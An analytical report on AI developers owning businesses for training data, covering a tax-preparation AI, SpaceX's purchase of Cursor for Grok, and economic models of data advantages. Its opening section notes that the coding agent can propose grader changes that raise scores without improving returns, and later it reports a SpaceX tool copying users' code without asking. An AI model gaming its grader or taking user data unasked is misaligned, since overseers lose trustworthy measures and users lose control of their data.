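Testing the revised system on cases it has not seen should show whether to release it. At Crete, OpenAI's coding agent first runs a proposed change on the kind of return that caused the problem, then on a wider set to check whether the fix has broken something else. An engineer reviews the change before release. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the system took about six weeks and a lot of supervision to reach 90% precision and recall on rental properties, meaning that about 90% of the values it filled in were right and it found about 90% of those it should have filled in. The engineers could then reuse much of this work for other complex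 parts of a return.

The agent may also propose changes to the grader, for example when the grader has counted an accountant's preference as an error. Such a change can be correct, but it raises the score without improving any tax returns, which is one reason an engineer reviews the agent's proposals. Tests also go out of date because tax forms and rules change every year.

After release, the new version drafts returns and generates new records, which differ from the earlier ones. Tax AI started with wage statements and other simple forms and later moved on to partners' shares of business income, so its later errors came from harder work. Accountants may also come to trust the drafts and check them less carefully. Corrections would then become rarer even if errors did not, and the firm would wrongly conclude that the system had improved. The firm could detect this by having accountants redo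 a few hundred returns without the AI draft, but that would take up time the system was supposed to save.

### What ownership adds

An AI developer can get some of these records without owning the business. Programmers write and correct their code inside one application, so the maker of a coding tool such as Cursor can see most of that work. The records of tax work are more scattered, and only the tax firm can connect them.

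The clearest gain from owning a business is access to outcomes that arrive late. A supplier whose contract ends after one year will probably never hear about an audit in year three, while an owner can keep the original draft and the audit letter together for as long as the law allows. The owner can also pay accountants to explain their choices, and click logs are no substitute for those explanations.

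Records of failed attempts are a less certain benefit. An accountant may first enter a new roof as a repair, then realise that the client must spread the cost over many years. The filed return shows only the second treatment. Training on a record of the first could help a model avoid that mistake, but *Echo* achieved its gains without training on the rejected proposals, so it is unclear how much such records add.

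A firm that can assign returns at random can remove a bias that affects all its other data. If it gives its easy returns to the AI and its difficult ones to senior staff, the AI will look better than it is. Even with random assignment, the hypothetical firm is large enough to detect only some effects. Suppose 10% of returns need a serious correction under the old version. With 5,000 returns in each group, a fall to 8% under the new version would be about 3.5 times the standard error, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the 40 audits would split into about 20 per group, far too few to show which version was better.

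### Limits that ownership does not remove

Clients keep their rights when a firm is bought. Accountants' professional rules forbid them to disclose confidential client information without consent, and many business clients add their own terms. These restrictions should therefore determine what enters the log. *What to Settle Before Client Tax Data Touches AI* (de la Fe, 2026) tells firm owners to settle in writing where client data may go.

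Under section 7216, US tax preparers need a client's consent to use the client's information for anything but preparing returns, even within their own firm, with some exceptions. Knowingly or recklessly breaking this rule is a crime. Data brokers now offer accounting firms money for records to train AI, but the law bars such sales even if the firm anonymises the records, according to The Professions Cloud's *AI Companies Want to Buy Your Firm's Data* (2026). The regulations do let a preparer compile statistics to run its own tax business and transfer them when it sells that business, so a buyer of the whole firm can get statistics that a buyer of data cannot. However, the regulations do not mention trained models, and it would be hard to argue that a model OpenAI sold to everyone supports one firm's tax practice.

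If training requires consent and half the clients give it, the 740 reliable labels in the example fall to about 370. Clients with complicated or embarrassing finances may be the least willing to consent, and a model would probably learn the most from their returns.

US privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) let a hospital use identifiable health records for treatment, payment and its own operations, but require the patient's authorisation for most other purposes. The rules stop applying once the hospital has removed 18 kinds of identifier, or an expert has found the risk of identifying anyone very small, which makes health records easier to sell than tax records in this respect. A developer that owned a hospital could train on these de-identified records. A rival could license similar ones from another hospital, so ownership is less valuable in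 health care than in tax.

European law restricts what personal data are used for as well as whether they are disclosed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collected personal data for one purpose generally needs consent, or a specific law, to use them for an incompatible one. Meta's programme drew this objection even though the company had installed the software only in the United States. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that employees write messages to do their jobs, and that feeding these to an AI model is "incompatible with that initial purpose". Meta told the Irish data protection authority that European employees' data were not part of the tool's "primary purpose". A developer that bought a European accounting firm would face a similar objection from the firm's clients, who supplied their papers to get a tax return done.

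## The SpaceX purchase of Cursor and the training of Grok

In 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion and trained its Grok models on records of how people used Cursor. This is the clearest case so far of an AI developer buying a business and training on its deployment data. But SpaceX trained Grok on those records before it owned Cursor, and it changed so much else about Grok at the same time that outsiders cannot tell how much the data helped.

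### From option to ownership

Software engineers use Cursor to write code with the help of AI models. Its maker, the San Francisco startup Anysphere, relied at first on models from other developers. One of them, Anthropic, then released a competing tool, Claude Code, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX cracks a $60B deal within days of Nasdaq debut*. SpaceX was also looking for help with Grok, which it had acquired in February 2026 by absorbing Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Grok lagged behind its rivals, especially at writing code, according to Dina (2026) in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*.

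In April SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the two companies' work together (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion*, 2026). On 16 June, days after its stock market debut, SpaceX disclosed a binding agreement to buy the company. It paid entirely in its own shares. SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and the purchase closed on 14 August (Cursor, 2026).

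Grok 4.5 came out five weeks before SpaceX owned Cursor. Grok 4.6 came out two days before the purchase closed, and its training data ran only to June. A contract was therefore enough to get Cursor's data into both models. The contract was unusual because Cursor expected either to be bought or to receive $10 billion, and it would probably have shared much less with an ordinary partner. The $10 billion is the closest thing to a public price for this kind of cooperation, but it also covered joint engineering work and would have served as a breakup fee, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026).

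The other $50 billion bought the product, the staff, the customers and control over future data. SpaceX stressed Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", which WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) took to mean access to new customers. Cursor gained the use of SpaceX's huge stock of AI chips.

### What Cursor recorded

Suppose a developer asks Cursor's agent to repair a login page. The agent opens six files, runs a test that fails, changes two lines and runs the test again. The developer keeps one change and rewrites the other. *Cursor provides xAI developer edit dataset*, a summary by the analyst site Sacra, describes such records as code changes tied to the surrounding code and the user's corrections. The tests provide an outcome label within minutes, whereas a tax audit can take years to provide one. But code can pass its tests and still be slow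 or insecure, and Cursor may never learn that a customer's website failed six months later.

Cursor had already trained models on data from its users before the deal. In September 2025 it described using reinforcement learning to improve Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model received a positive score when users accepted a suggestion and a negative one when they rejected it. Cursor reported that the improved model made 21% fewer suggestions and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Some of that gain probably came from withholding doubtful suggestions, as with Tencent's CodeBuddy.

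Cursor built its larger model, Composer 2.5, from Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model whose weights anyone can download. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor trained it further, first on code and then in a simulation of Cursor's own agent software. The engineers used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version. A competitor could make such tasks without having any users. On an index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 scored 63, close to the best results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (67) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (65). Cursor did not disclose the additional training data, so the contribution of users' records is unknown.

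### Whose data the companies used

Cursor does not train models, including Grok 4.5, on the data of customers who switch on its Privacy Mode. More than 50% of users had the setting on, according to the company's security page as quoted in a customer's post on Cursor's forum, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. The post dates from the free trial of an earlier Grok model, so the share may have changed. If it still held in 2026, the training data came from fewer than half of Cursor's users, and probably not from typical ones. A bank has more reason than a student to protect its code, so the data should contain relatively little of the large private software that companies maintain.

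SpaceXAI has published few details about its use of Cursor data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), prepared for the European market, lists "anonymized Cursor workflow data" only among the additional data for Grok 4.6. The section on user data covers interactions with Grok, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. The summary does not explain how the Cursor records were anonymised. Code is difficult to anonymise because comments, file names and passwords can all identify its owner.

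The records may also include answers from rival models, because many developers used Claude or GPT models inside Cursor. Training Grok on these answers would be distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Cursor did not say in its launch post whether the companies had filtered these answers out.

### What "trillions of tokens" contributed

According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, SpaceXAI and Cursor first trained a new general model, then gave it supplementary training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In a post that Backlist archived, Musk wrote that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into the supplementary training and that there was more to come.

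Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the model could learn from existing software and from interactions between developers and agents. The interactions are scarcer because public archives hold mostly finished code, while Cursor's logs can include an agent's mistake, the error message and the fix. A model trained on many such fixes should recover better from its own mistakes during long tasks.

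The size of the dataset is hard to interpret. SpaceXAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in total, but that is the highest option on the form, so Cursor's share could be large or only a few per cent. Agent logs also tend to contain repeated text. An agent that reads a 5,000-token file 40 times adds 200,000 tokens to the log, unless someone removes the copies. Tencent's engineers, by contrast, reported their gains with a main training set of 50,000 selected examples.

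### Results at release

Grok 4.5 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). That was 16 points above the previous Grok and fourth overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 (60) and Opus 4.8 (56) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (55). Grok 4.5 also cost less to run, at $2.49 per coding task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5.

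Other results were less favorable to Grok 4.5. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, it scored 62% when SpaceXAI ran the first version, but 53% when outsiders ran a revised version, on which Fable 5 scored 70%.

CursorBench, Cursor's own test, might have been the best check of whether the data helped with the kind of work people do in Cursor, but the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's source code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the test. Cursor disclosed the mistake in a footnote, left the score out of its results and said the exact impact was unclear. Handy AI concluded that the model had memorised the answers, but Cursor did not say this, and a copy of the code would not necessarily contain the answers. Such accidents happen more easily when the company that supplies the training data also writes the test.

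### Later versions

Grok 4.6 is in the same model family as Grok 4.5 and has about 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists several changes from Grok 4.5, including more training on Cursor data, more material written by other models, a better training method and new practice tasks. The table compares the two versions at the same effort setting and includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting.

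| Test | Type of work | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Coding in Cursor | 66.7% | 69.9% | Below 70.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Code that project maintainers would accept | 56.6% | 61.3% | 63.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long programming tasks | 54.0% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Work on the command line | 15.7% | 26.0% | 43.5% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 47.1% | 57.5% | 60.6% |

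Grok 4.6 improved least on CursorBench, the test closest to Cursor's data. Grok 4.5 may already have learned most of what it could from that data, or the leaked code may still have inflated its score. At a higher effort setting, Grok 4.6 reached 70.8% and beat every other model Cursor tested.

This lead did not last. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7, which was available by November 2026, scored 46.3% on the harder CursorBench 4.0, compared with 51.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.7 was much further behind Fable 5.1 on command-line work, at 37.6% against 57.9%. Its widest lead was on a benchmark of legal work, where it scored 19.6%, compared with 6.7% for Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cursor's exclusive data probably do not explain that lead, because its users write software. The published coding comparison leaves out OpenAI's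 newer GPT-6 models.

### Data, size and practice

Grok 4.5's 16-point rise had several possible causes. The model was three times as large as its predecessor, according to SuanNi's *Inside Grok-5 and MiniMax-M3*. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that SpaceXAI trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The training included hundreds of thousands of scored tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *xAI launches Grok 4.5 with 62% DeepSWE score*. The companies also added scientific papers and other material unrelated to programming.

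Some of the improvement almost certainly came from the model's size and the broader training material. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose from 35% to 52%, and logs of people fixing software contain few facts about history or medicine. The model also guessed more often, and its hallucination rate on the test rose from 25% to 54%. Its rating on a range of professional tasks was 1,526, up from 1,085 for Grok 4.3. Cursor's data may have helped a little with these tasks, since SpaceXAI argues that an agent needs coding skills to work with any digital tool or file.

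The practice tasks are harder to separate from the purchase. Engineers specified a problem and a way to check the answer, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment. Cursor says that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI on coding agent pricing* says that reinforcement learning did the most to improve the model's problem-solving. If so, the expertise of Cursor's engineers may have mattered more than its user data, and a rival could hire such engineers without buying a coding tool.

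The companies have not published a comparison of two copies of the model trained in the same way, one with Cursor's records and one without, which would isolate the effect of the data. Grok 4.6 removes the difference in size but not the differences in method and practice tasks, and Grok 4.7 again has a larger base model. Handy AI called Grok 4.5 the first evidence that the best data about developers' work can partly substitute for the best model. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that a company with a lot of computing power built a much bigger model and trained it well.

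### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It cited Twitter's breach of its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI also withheld Astra, its next model.

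Cursor said that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its traffic, so losing them would have mattered little at first. Being unable to offer Astra might have hurt Cursor more, because developers choose a tool partly for its models. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk responded that he "couldn't care less", while Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said the company was talking to OpenAI. Hours after the announcement, Anthropic said it planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic competes with Cursor, but it also rents computing capacity from SpaceX under a $45 billion deal, so it had reasons to stay on good terms with SpaceX.

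OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. It extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models, now including Astra, in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed "Grok Build" that week, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the agreement gives stronger protection over how others use its models and their outputs. If this bars SpaceX from training on sessions that use OpenAI's models, those sessions will bring in revenue but little training data.

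SpaceX told Reuters that it was "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). It has a commercial reason to support them, since a tool that offered only Grok would probably attract fewer developers and so collect fewer records.

No public figures exist on how many customers left because of the purchase. Few would have had to leave over OpenAI's decision, because developers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. Trust in the new owner may matter more. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* found that a separate SpaceX coding tool had copied users' code to the company's storage without asking, and called this reason enough for companies to ban that tool. Worried Cursor customers can instead turn on Privacy Mode, which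 lets them keep using the product without giving SpaceX the data.

### How competition authorities treated the deal

The purchase needed regulatory approval. SatNews (2026) reported on 13 August that US federal reviews were nearly complete, and the deal closed the next day, 59 days after SpaceX disclosed the agreement. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains that when a US merger requires notification, the companies may not close until a waiting period has ended. The authorities evidently let that period end without going to court, and there is no public sign that they set conditions on data or rivals' access to Cursor.

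IPWatchdog's *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack* (2026) had anticipated a mild response, arguing in May that a purchase would probably increase competition even though it would combine a supplier with a customer and join two firms in the same field. Grok's position supports this view, since SpaceX was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

A decision to block the purchase would have come too late to keep Cursor's data out of Grok. The companies had already trained on the data under their April partnership, and Grok 4.5 was on sale while the review continued.

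## When a data lead grows and when it fades: the economic models

Grok led on Cursor's own coding test only briefly. Economic models help explain why a data lead might fade like this and what would make one grow. A lead lasts longer when additional records keep improving the product and old records stay useful. How readily customers switch also matters, because if they all move to a slightly better product, their data move with them.

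### How error falls as data accumulate

A learning curve relates a model's performance to the amount of data it has learned from. Many experiments in machine learning fit a power law, according to Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, although some researchers found that a logarithmic curve fits better. A common form of the power law is:

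error = E + A × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of records, A is a constant, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for example because a client forgot to mention an account. The rest, A × N^(−b), is the reducible error, and b determines how fast it falls.

Ten times as much data multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−b), which cuts it by about 21% if b = 0.1 and 68% if b = 0.5. Halving the reducible error takes four times as much data if b = 0.5, but about 1,000 times as much if b = 0.1. A developer with ten times its rival's data could therefore have a modest lead or a very large one, depending on b.

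Even on the faster curve, later records reduce error by less than earlier ones. With b = 0.5, going from 100 tax returns to 10,000 removes 90% of the reducible error. Another 10,000 returns remove only about 3% of the reducible error at 100 returns.

The last few errors may still be the most valuable to remove. The economists Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of a self-driving car in a dust storm. Such edge cases are rare, but nobody will ride in the car until it can handle them. The same is true of tax returns, although the errors are less dangerous. If a system gets 98% of fields right and its errors are independent, only about 5% of returns with 150 fields will be free of errors. At 99.9% accuracy, about 86% will be, and an accountant could stop checking every line.

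Raising accuracy from 98% to 99.9% means cutting errors by a factor of 20. If all the errors are reducible, this takes 400 times as much data when b = 0.5 and about ten trillion times as much when b = 0.1. No accounting firm could collect that much data, so when b = 0.1 a firm would have to reach 99.9% some other way, and its rivals might do the same.

Tucker and colleagues point out that a training method that needs less data makes it easier for entrants to reach a given level of performance, but also improves the performance of firms that already have a lot of data. The effect on a lead depends on the kind of improvement. If a new method makes every record twice as useful, the ratio between the leader's and the entrant's reducible errors stays the same. But a better general model may work more like giving both firms the same amount of extra data, which would bring that ratio closer to one.

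Suppose an incumbent has 1,000 corrected returns, an entrant has 100, and b = 0.5. The entrant's reducible error is 3.2 times the incumbent's. If a new general model is worth 10,000 returns to each, the totals become 11,000 and 10,100, and the entrant's error is only 4% higher. Progress in general models can therefore erase most of a lead built on deployment data. But Tucker and colleagues note that the leader gains most if the improvement makes only the leader's product good enough for customers to trust.

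### How quickly data go out of date

Old records lose value as the world changes, which helps an entrant catch up. Suppose that a data stock loses half its value every year and that an incumbent adds F records a year. The incumbent's stock settles at 2F, where it loses F and gains F each year. An entrant that also collects F a year has F after the first year, 1.5F after the second and 1.75F after the third, which is 87.5% of the incumbent's stock. If b = 0.5, the entrant's reducible error is then only 7% higher than the incumbent's.

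Few kinds of data are likely to age so fast. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, measured how Reddit posts age. They trained a small language model on 100 megabytes of posts from one period, tested how well it predicted the next word in later posts, and calculated how much fresh text would have done equally well. If 40 megabytes of fresh posts match 100 megabytes of old ones, the old data are 40% effective.

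The time for this effectiveness to halve ranged from about 3 years for world news to 13 for technology and more than 100 for history. The table applies two of these half-lives to the entrant.

| Half-life of the data | Entrant's stock after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (assumed) | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 3 years (world news) | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| 12.8 years (technology) | 5% | 15% | 42% |

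The half-lives are only a rough guide to business data, because predicting Reddit posts is very different from preparing tax returns. The decline was also uneven. Political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value in 2015, as discussion turned towards the next presidential election. A major tax reform could likewise remove most of the value of an archive of returns.

The entrant in the table collects as many records each year as the incumbent, which is a generous assumption. If it had a tenth of the incumbent's customers, it would never have more than a tenth of the incumbent's stock, however fast the data aged. A larger firm therefore keeps its advantage even when rapid ageing removes the benefit of starting early. Valavi and colleagues conclude that where data age fast, firms should care more about a continuing flow of data than about an archive. This is a reason for a developer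 to own a business that will keep producing records instead of buying its old files.

### Rising returns first, diminishing returns later

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) includes both learning curves and the ageing of data. Each firm tries to choose the best way of making its product, but the best way drifts over time. The further the firm's choice is from the best one, the worse its product. Each firm's sales produce data about what the best choice will be in the next period, so a firm that sells more learns more.

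Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's knowledge, Ω, by the precision of its forecast, which is 1 divided by the expected squared error. The standard rule for updating such a forecast, the Kalman filter, gives:

next Ω = 1 / (ρ²/Ω + σ²) + n/v

Here ρ is how strongly the best choice persists from one period to the next, σ² is the variance of its random drift, n is the number of new data points, and v is the variance of the noise in each point. The first term is the old knowledge that survives.

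This rule reduces large leads faster than small ones. Suppose ρ and σ² both equal 1, and one firm has knowledge of 9 while another has 1. After one period, before either adds new data, they have 0.9 and 0.5. A lead of nine to one has shrunk to less than two to one, because knowing precisely where the target was is of limited use once it has moved.

A firm with very little data faces the opposite problem. Its product is poor, so it sells little and collects little new data. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this a data poverty trap. Returns to data rise at this stage because each improvement brings in more sales and more data. A firm may sell at a loss to get started. An AI developer that buys an established accounting firm avoids the trap, since the firm's clients will bring in their papers even if the first version of the AI system is bad.

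In the long run, diminishing returns dominate because a forecasting error cannot fall below zero and some events are unpredictable however much data a firm has. Farboodi and Veldkamp make an exception for data used in research and development, because such data can sustain growth by leading to new products or methods. This matters for drug development, where records could help discover a medicine as well as run a trial more smoothly.

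The model explains how the value of data changes as a firm grows. It cannot show one firm driving out another, because every firm in it is too small to influence prices.

### Which firm wins the customers

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model competition between an incumbent and an entrant. To a customer, each firm's product is worth s + f(N), where s is its value without any learning and f(N) is the value added by learning from N earlier periods of sales, up to a ceiling. Each period the firms set prices, and all customers buy from the one that offers better value for money. Either firm may sell at a loss to win customers and their data.

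The entrant wins in every period if s_E − s_I is at least Δ, where

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δʲ [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)]

The sum runs over all future periods j = 0, 1, 2, …, and δ is the weight firms give to next period's income relative to this period's. So Δ is a weighted average of the incumbent's learning advantage, comparing a future in which the incumbent serves everyone with one in which the entrant does. Δ therefore depends on the data each firm could still collect as well as the data it already has.

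For example, suppose an incumbent's tax software has finished learning, and this learning adds $10 of value per return. An entrant's software is the same except that its learning adds nothing in the first year, $7 in the second and $14 from the third year on. With δ = 0.9, the weighted average is $11.97 for the entrant and $10 for the incumbent, so the entrant wins despite starting with no data. With δ = 0.5, the entrant's average is $5.25 and it loses. The entrant needs patient investors, because in the first year it must charge at least $10 less than the incumbent. The model leaves out any difficulty in raising money from investors and assumes that both firms know their learning curves in advance, which is unrealistic for AI.

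Hagiu and Wright compare across-user learning, which improves the product for everyone, with within-user learning, which improves it only for the customer who supplied the data. The same inequality determines which firm wins in both cases, but the winner earns more with across-user learning. With within-user learning, customers can foresee that they will lose more by leaving as the product adapts to them, so they demand a lower price at the start.

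The combination of the two especially favours an incumbent. Customers who expect to be locked in want to join the firm that other customers will join, because its product will improve most. If everyone expects the incumbent to win, it may win even when the entrant's product would have been more valuable. Customers may not benefit from the incumbent's learning. In the model, the winner only has to match the loser's offer, so it keeps the value of any further improvement. The loser also offers smaller discounts as its chances of winning decline.

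Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, applies this to language models for businesses. A customised model gets better as a company's staff use it, but the supplier keeps the learning separate from its general model. The customer becomes less likely to switch, but the supplier has no better product to offer the next customer. An owner of 50 accounting firms could combine the firms' corrections to the model, as far as the law and clients' consent allow, turning within-user learning into across-user learning. This is a stronger reason for a developer to own the firms than the size of any one firm's archive.

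### How a small lead can take the whole market

Hagiu and Wright consider data network effects usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those of a phone network. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. In their model, two firms take turns to invest in quality, and the cost of improving quality by x is:

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

D is the firm's share of customers in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of improvement, and α is the importance of user data. The second term shrinks as D rises, so improvement costs less for a firm with more customers. If α and γ are both 0.5, an improvement of 0.4 costs 0.09 for a firm with three quarters of the market and 0.19 for its rival.

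The leader's lower costs let it pull further ahead, which brings in more customers and lowers its costs again. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that almost any difference in starting quality eventually tips the market to one firm. With the same α and γ and 20 periods to go, fewer than 2% of the starting gaps at which both firms have customers let both keep customers throughout. Once the market has tipped, both firms invest little. The weaker firm gives up because it knows the leader can match any improvement more cheaply, so the leader no longer needs to invest much.

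This result depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had a limit, the weaker firm would catch up once the leader got close to that limit, provided that some customers always preferred the weaker firm. Tax preparation has an obvious limit, a complete and correct return, but tax advice may not have one. The model's cost formula also gives customer data the same benefit at every level of quality, which contradicts the learning curves above.

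Prüfer and Schottmüller also describe a domino effect. If data from one market improve a product in another, a firm that dominates the first has an advantage in the second. An AI developer might use tax records to improve bookkeeping, then use bookkeeping records to assess loans. The effect depends on data being useful in both markets, so corrected tax returns would be of little use to Shield, Thrive Holdings' IT support group.

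Diminishing returns may not prevent tipping if customers react strongly to small differences in quality. In *Competing Bandits*, Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that each had to learn which of ten options worked best, using only data from their own customers. In the main simulations, 2,000 customers arrived one by one and chose the firm with the better average over its last 100 results. This made experimenting risky, because a bad result could drive the next customer away.

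A head start of 200 customers decided most of the contest. In the simulations where the ten options varied most in quality, an entrant facing an incumbent with this lead won 0.3% of the market when both firms used the most advanced of three learning methods. The entrant's best response was to stop experimenting, which raised its share to 12%. Even when both firms started together, one often began winning every remaining customer early on, after an average of 68 customers in one pairing.

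Aridor and colleagues then separated the incumbent's extra data from its established reputation, and found that either one alone gave it a large advantage. They argue that researchers who study diminishing returns miss this effect because they look at a firm without its competitors. Another 200 records may improve a product only slightly, but that can be enough to attract nearly every later customer.

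The model's weak point is its assumption that customers notice and act on every difference. When the researchers let a small fraction of customers choose at random, a firm with a sufficiently better learning method eventually won all the other customers, because the random ones gave it enough data to improve. Accounting clients probably behave more like this, since few compare error rates and many stay with the same accountant for years. Programmers can try a new coding tool in an afternoon, so a small lead is more likely to keep growing in that market.

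### Why rivals might refuse to pool their data

If a leader's advantage comes from having more data, smaller rivals could combine theirs. Tong and Manea use a two-period model of two identical firms to examine when rivals would want to do this. Each firm buys capacity K, such as warehouse robots, and can add more later. Robots used in the first period produce an amount of data N, which raises the productivity of every robot in the second period, η(N). N equals a firm's own first-period capacity if the firms keep their data separate, or their combined first-period capacity if they pool it.

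When each unit of output earns a fixed amount r, a firm's profit is:

rKᵢ₁η(0) − c₁Kᵢ₁²/2 + δ[rKᵢ₂η(N) − c₂(Kᵢ₂ − Kᵢ₁)²/2]

The first two terms are revenue and the cost of robots in the first period. The terms in brackets are revenue and the cost of robots in the second period, when the firm pays only for additional robots. More data makes each robot more productive, so the firm buys more of them.

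At fixed prices, pooling data always raises total profit if learning has any effect. A firm in the pool could buy as many robots as it would have bought alone and have its rival's data as well as its own. It can't do worse than it would alone, and it may do better by adjusting its purchases. But both firms still buy too few robots at first, because neither counts the benefit of its data to the other.

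Pooling data may even reduce early purchases if the learning curve flattens soon, because each firm can rely on the other's data and has less reason to produce its own. If the curve stays steep, the higher productivity encourages both firms to buy more. Tong and Manea conclude that the outcome depends on how long an industry keeps learning, not on how fast it learns at first.

The case for pooling weakens when the firms compete and extra output lowers the price. Tong and Manea let each firm decide at the outset whether to share, and the pool forms only if both agree. In the simplest version, each firm has K robots in both periods and the price is a − mQ, where Q is total output and m is how much the price falls with each additional unit. The firms then agree to pool only if

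m < a / [2K(η_pooled + η_separate)]

For example, if a = 100, K = 10, and productivity per robot is 1 with separate data and 1.5 with pooled data, the threshold is 100 / (20 × 2.5) = 2.

| Fall in price per extra unit (m) | Price, separate data | Revenue per firm | Price, pooled data | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 800 | 70 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 60 | 600 | 40 | 600 |
| 2.2 | 56 | 560 | 34 | 510 |

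Pooling raises total output from 20 to 30 in every row. In the last row, each firm loses more from the lower price than it gains from the extra output, so it prefers less productive robots. More generally, pooling is profitable in this version when it raises the industry's total revenue. This happens if demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% cut in price raises sales by more than 1%. In simulations with more firms, the gain from pooling rose slightly with the number of competitors in an elastic market. In a market that could absorb little more output, the gain was negative throughout.

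Demand for tax returns is probably inelastic, because a household files one a year even if the price halves. Rival accounting firms would therefore have good reason not to pool their data. A roll-up can still pool data across its firms because it owns them all. While it remains small, its extra output hardly affects the price, so it is close to the fixed-price case, in which pooling is always profitable. Current, Thrive Holdings' accounting group, is still small enough for this to apply.

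The firms in Tong and Manea's model start out identical, so the model cannot show how a lead grows. Tong and Manea conjecture that small early differences between suppliers could become lasting advantages, but they leave this to later work.

### Conditions for a durable lead

Together, the models suggest that a data lead lasts if the learning curve is steep and does not flatten, the data age slowly, what a firm learns from one customer helps it serve others, and rivals cannot get similar data. A firm whose data age quickly can still keep its lead, but only while it has more customers than its rivals.

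| Condition | Accounting | Coding | Drug development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve that does not flatten | Only for unusual returns | Likely for long, difficult tasks | Likely, but records are few |
| Slow ageing | Partly, as forms and rules change every year | Doubtful, as tools and models change quickly | Yes, for most laboratory results |
| Learning across customers | Yes, where law and consent allow | Yes | Uncertain between diseases |
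| Exclusive access | Weak, as thousands of firms do similar work | Weak, as several developers run coding tools | Strong for unpublished results |

In accounting, most of the early improvement comes from common forms, and rivals can collect enough of those. Hagiu and Wright also stress that a data lead is worth little if competitors can see and copy the resulting feature. For example, Tax AI kept missing the fair rental days field, but a competitor could learn about that field by reading the form. A lasting lead is more plausible for complicated returns, such as those of partnerships with foreign income, if one owner sees far more of them than anyone else.

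Coding data carry over well between customers. After training on edits made inside Tencent, the company's CodeBuddy tool also improved for programmers elsewhere. But such data are not exclusive to Cursor, because OpenAI and Anthropic have popular coding tools of their own. Cursor's data may also lose value faster than the technology posts on Reddit did. Many of its records show how programmers corrected a particular model, and those corrections become less useful once a newer model stops making those mistakes. SpaceX therefore has more to gain from Cursor's future users than from the data it has already collected, so it has to keep the tool attractive to them.

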